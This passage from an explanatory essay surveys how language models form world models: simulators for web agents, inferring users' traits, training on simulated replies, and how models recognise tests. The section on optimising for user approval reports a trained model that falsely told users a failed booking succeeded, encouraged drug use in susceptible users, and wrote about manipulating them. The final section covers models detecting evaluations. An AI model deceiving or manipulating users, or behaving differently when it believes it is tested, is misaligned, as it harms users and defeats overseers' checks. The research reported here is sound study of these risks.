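
Given two positions, the model seems to compute the force, as Newton would. Given 100, it seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would, which makes its long-range predictions more accurate. So a model that fails a test for Newton's laws may still have a coherent way of representing the orbits, and one that suits the task better. However, fitting an ellipse gives a model little basis for predicting what would happen if something knocked the planet off course. The evidence that the model uses either method also comes only from probes.

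### Language models as simulators

A language model can serve as a world model if it takes the history and an action as input and predicts what the environment would show next. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to do this in seven domains, including websites, Android phones, search engines and computer terminals. Developers can use such simulators to train agents without using a real website, or to compare actions before taking one.

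Most of a web page stays the same after a click, so a model that copies the old page gets nearly everything right. To avoid rewarding such copying, *DynaWeb* (2026) trains its model to describe only what changes, then has it apply the description to the old page.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) points out another weakness of recordings of real browsing, which is that they contain only the action someone took. An agent choosing between "Add to basket" and "Buy now" needs predictions for both. The paper describes earlier agents that predict the page each action would lead to and rank the actions accordingly. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) reviews several systems of this kind and concludes that predicting observations can improve an agent's decisions. The agent doesn't need an accurate simulator to decide better, since a rough prediction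 that "Buy now" will charge the user's card is enough to rule it out.

State that doesn't appear on the screen is especially hard to simulate. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which may produce no informative output. A simulator that predicts an empty response is correct whether or not it has recorded the deletion. If it hasn't, the error shows up only when the agent lists the folder, perhaps many steps later, and the deleted file still appears. As in the 1,000-row game, checking one step at a time would miss the error.

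Results on a logic puzzle suggest that general language models can have this problem even when they seem competent. Vafa and colleagues asked eight models to work out where three people were sitting from a series of clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of partial clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was only 0.21 out of 1. The newest models might do much better, but solving every puzzle with a full set of clues wouldn't show that they do.

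### How errors accumulate

In a long simulation, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. The formula from LeCun's argument about compounding errors gives the chance that every step is right:

| Accuracy per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The 37% figure comes from 0.99¹⁰⁰. As with text, the formula is only a rough guide. Some errors don't matter, such as the wrong date at the bottom of a web page. Others make further errors more likely because they take the simulation into situations unlike the training data.

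The orbit experiments show the second effect clearly. Liu and colleagues gave a model 50 correct positions and had it generate the next 50. Its first errors were small, but they grew, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The model had always trained on correct histories, as in teacher forcing, so it had never learned to recover from a slightly wrong one. Adding moderate random noise to the past positions during training made the generated orbits much more accurate.

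An agent can also plan a few steps ahead, take one action, and replace its prediction with what happened. MuZero does this by starting a new search from the real position at every move, so the errors from one search don't carry over to the next. This works less well when the agent can't see the whole state. An agent using a computer can correct a wrong prediction about the screen by looking at it, but if it has lost track of a deleted file, it may not find out until it tries to open the file.

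## Inferring what users want and how they will respond

A chatbot's environment is mostly its user, and much of the user's state is not stated in the text. The model has to infer who is typing, what they want and how they might react to an answer. Next-token training already develops this ability to some extent.

### Why predicting text rewards inferring the writer

How a text continues depends on who wrote it and why. Someone who writes "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" probably holds other unusual beliefs, and a model that takes this into account will predict the next words better. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested this idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes the statements in set A, another believes those in set B, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists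 ten statements its author believes but doesn't give the author's type.

Suppose A and B are equally large and have no statements in common. An author who believes both then picks from A half the time, so after k statements that all come from A, the chance that the author believes only A is

1 / ( 1 + (1/2)^k )

This is 67% after one statement and 97% after five. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles, and a linear probe on its hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles, which is about the best any method could do under the same assumptions. When he started the network from the average hidden state for A articles, it wrote like an A author 89% of the time.

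The network therefore represents the author and uses that representation. This representation is a belief state like those Shai and colleagues found in small transformers, except that it concerns a writer instead of a machine. Andreas describes a similar result on real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing its value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

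### A chatbot's internal estimate of its user

These networks continued a text in its author's voice, but a chatbot has to reply to the author. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, therefore looked for a representation of the user in Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B. They trained linear probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they used language models to generate 13,900 conversations by role-playing users with assigned traits.

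To read a user attribute, the researchers added an unfinished chatbot message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained a probe on the hidden state at its last token. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations they hadn't been trained on. But adding that message is practically asking the model for an estimate, so the result doesn't show that the model makes one unprompted. A second set of probes, which is more informative because it read the end of the user's last message instead, was right 91% to 96% of the time.

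Chen and colleagues then steered the model with the directions from the second set while it answered 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 compared the answers under opposite settings, such as high and low status, and matched them to the right settings in 93% to 100% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the effects were hard to foresee. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's status set to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

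They also tested the probes on 19 people, who could see the model's estimates on a dashboard and change them. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. The artificial conversations were probably easier to classify because the prompts had asked for the trait to show. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women. In one case the dashboard showed a man as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses to him, so the probe seems to have correctly read the model's mistaken estimate of his gender.

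The steering results are good evidence that the model uses its estimate of the user, but they don't show that it predicts what the user will say next. It could have learned from its training text that advice to poorer people mentions cheaper travel, without representing how anyone would react to it.

### An unspoken diagnosis that selects a question

A model's choice of question could depend more directly on the expected reply. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The prompt asked which one other symptom to ask her about. Haiku's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

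The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active. The pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders. So the network had inferred a diagnosis that it hadn't written, and this diagnosis determined the question.

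It is less clear whether Haiku chose the question for what the answer would reveal. Suppose preeclampsia has a probability of 60% and a bile duct disorder 40%. (The numbers are invented.) If a symptom occurs in half of preeclampsia cases and 5% of the others, a "yes" raises the probability of preeclampsia to

0.6 × 0.5 / ( 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 ) = 94%

If another symptom occurs in 80% of both groups, a "yes" leaves the probability at 60%. A model that just named a typical symptom of the leading diagnosis might ask about either symptom. Lindsey and colleagues raise this problem in another case, where Haiku asks whether a man with signs of heart failure has chest pain. They couldn't tell from the attribution graph whether Haiku compared how likely chest pain is under each diagnosis.

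### Inferring a goal and predicting a reply

The two abilities correspond to two different probabilities:

P( goal | conversation so far )

P( user's reply | conversation so far, model's response )

How a user will respond depends on what the model writes, so a model that estimates the probability of a response has a world model in which its own outputs are actions. A model can infer what users want without being able to predict how they will respond, and vice versa. For example, it might infer that a customer wants a refund but fail to predict that asking for the order number again will annoy them. It might also respond well without estimating either, if training has taught it a habit that suits most customers.

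Patching or steering could distinguish planning around an expected reply from a learned habit. If researchers changed the model's representation of the expected reply and its response changed to match, the model would be planning around that reply. The available evidence comes mostly from changing the training and observing behaviour, so a learned habit is hard to rule out.

### Training on simulated replies

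When someone asks a question about "football", they may mean soccer or the American game. Chatbots often pick one meaning and answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this comes from the way people rate responses during training. A rater who sees only one turn may prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a question that hasn't yet helped anyone. Their method scores a question by what happens afterwards:

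1. The model drafts several clarifying questions and a direct answer.
2. Simulated users reply to each question. There is one user for each answer that human annotators had accepted.
3. The model answers each user.
4. The score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. A direct answer wins ties.

If two of three users mean soccer and the third means another sport, a direct answer about soccer scores 2/3. A clarifying question that separates the two groups can score 3/3. If everyone still gets the soccer answer after the question, it also scores 2/3, and the direct answer is preferred when scores are tied.

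Zhang and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on 1,960 questions. These are the F1 scores out of 100, where the models in the last three rows always ask a question first:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Examples of clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Examples, then single-turn ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
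| Examples, then simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The first row is a doubtful baseline. GPT-4 played the users and had the answer each user expected. The researchers rejected replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it. Llama 3's score rose from 31.2 to 42.9 even on questions that annotators considered unambiguous. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can also help a model recover correct answers when nothing is ambiguous, but real users usually don't know the answer and couldn't give such hints. The last two rows make a fairer comparison because both kinds of model had the same help.

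They also trained a version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering. Its choices matched the human labels for ambiguous questions 53.7% of the time, hardly better than the 52.1% from choosing at random while asking equally often. It did better at answering directly when the question was clear and its answer was right (61.9% against 55.4%). It seems to have learned more about when its answers are reliable than about when users might mean different things by the same question.

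Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the approach to longer tasks. For a response m, the reward is an average over simulated continuations of the conversation:

reward(m) = average of R( conversation so far + m + continuation )

R = success at the user's goal − min( λ × tokens, 1 ) + interactivity

The second term penalises long conversations, and λ sets how severe the penalty is. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. Simulating whole conversations would take too much computation, so the program stops after a few turns. Stopping after two turns gave a good balance between computation and results.

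In one example, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary Llama model wrote code immediately, assuming that it should convert the text to lower case and drop common words. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both responses scored zero on immediate task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher than the code when simulated continuations of the conversation were used to score them. With invented numbers, a conversation that ends in failure might score 0 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, and one that ends in working code might score 1 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.5.

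The trained model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems with simulated users, compared with 12.5% for the original model when its prompt encouraged it to ask questions. A study with 201 people is better evidence that the training is useful, because the users were real. They wrote documents with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. Some complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

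On a separate test, the trained model asked a question in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training. It also asked in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%. So it can partly tell when a question is needed, but it also learned to ask more often in general.

In both projects, a program simulated the user's replies during training, much as search programs supplied the training data for some chess networks. The finished model may have learned only which questions tend to earn reward. A model that habitually asked about preferences before writing code would earn much of the same reward as one that predicted how each user would reply.

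### How well models simulate users

Language models predict replies explicitly when they play the user, but chatbots aren't especially good at it. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated users who had asked a multiple-choice question and been told by the assistant that it didn't know the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer the question itself. It also almost never ended a conversation when the real user had.

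Naous and colleagues therefore trained an eight-billion-parameter model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. They measured its predictions by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. On conversations from a different collection, UserLM-8b scored 7.4, while the best chatbot playing a user scored 20.8. UserLM-8b also stayed in role 94% of the time.

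A GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% on a set of coding and maths tasks when GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't run the same tasks with real people, and UserLM-8b often made demands that weren't part of the task. It's therefore unclear which score is closer to what the assistant would get with real users.

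*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar to one another, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people, and got more favourable feedback from them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulations with about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, and finds that simulators miss some domain-specific behaviour.

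Asking a language model to judge realism doesn't solve the problem. In *ToolTurns* (2026), the judge gave simulated users an average score of 0.851 and reference dialogues 0.772, partly because the simulated conversations were longer and the scoring rewarded follow-up questions. A model can therefore produce plausible replies that differ systematically from what people would write. An assistant trained on such replies may learn to suit users who are more patient than real ones.

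### When training rewards the user's approval

Training can also reward the user's reaction itself, such as a thumbs-up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In one task, the user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model reported it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the false claims stopped, but the model still learned to discourage booking.

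In another task, users told the model that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. A small calculation shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose that encouraging a susceptible user earns a points more than good advice would, and encouraging anyone else loses b points:

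encourage everyone: 0.02a − 0.98b

encourage only susceptible users: 0.02a

Encouraging everyone is worthwhile only if a is more than 49 times b. Encouraging only the susceptible users is always worthwhile, provided the model can recognise them. Here it could use descriptions of each user's background, which often implied that a susceptible user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model also targeted susceptible users when the descriptions lacked these hints.

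The model must distinguish the two kinds of user somehow, but it doesn't have to predict their reactions. A rule that links certain descriptions to encouragement would earn the same reward. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes wrote about manipulating users, usually on the grounds that it was for their own good. As with the cosine Haiku made up, this reasoning may not have produced the answer.

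In a third task, the feedback came after a longer delay. The user asked whether to try something harmful, then acted, and rated later messages more highly if they had gone ahead. The model learned to leave out the risks. This looks more like steering someone towards a later reaction, but reinforcement can produce it without any internal prediction of that reaction. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on conversations of as many as ten turns was unstable. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they acknowledge that the third task's feedback was unrealistic. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with a user population in which 2% were susceptible.

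Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily or flatter them, also appears in models that researchers haven't trained to show it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews studies in which larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones did, and in which AI systems endorsed people's actions more often than other people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes moral sycophancy, in which a model supports whichever side of a moral conflict the user takes.

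In experiments that *SWAY* (2026) cites, models were substantially more sycophantic when users made a statement than when they asked a question, and even more so when the user wrote in the first person. This could be because the models predict what the user will approve of, since "I believe this plan will work" reveals more about what the user hopes to hear than "Will this plan work?" The result fits equally well with a habit of agreeing with any opinion in the prompt. One could test which explanation is right by telling the model that this user gives low ratings to people who agree with them. A model that predicts approval should then disagree more often.

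### Recognising a test

When a model recognises a test, it is inferring something about the person who wrote the prompt, because a researcher checking for bad behaviour has a different purpose from an ordinary user. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions that Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about being tested during an information-retrieval task, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the exact purpose of alignment tests.

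Open models also represent the difference internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 35 models and reports AUROCs of up to 0.86, with the best layer typically just before the middle of the network. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models recognise tests better.

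However, tests often differ from ordinary requests in style. A probe may succeed because the prompt looks like an exam question, even if the network doesn't represent that anyone is testing it. Steering experiments have so far given little evidence that models do represent this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that adding the test direction at a single layer hardly changed the behaviour of three models. The paper suggests that the information is spread over many layers, so changing behaviour requires a stronger intervention across several of them. Alternatively, those models may make little use of the information.

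Developers can also count how often a model states that it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety evaluations and in ordinary use. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, which try to get round a model's safeguards. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Even when a model does mention the test, this doesn't show that it predicts how the examiner will score its answer. The model may behave more cautiously because it makes that prediction, or because its training rewarded caution on similar-looking prompts.
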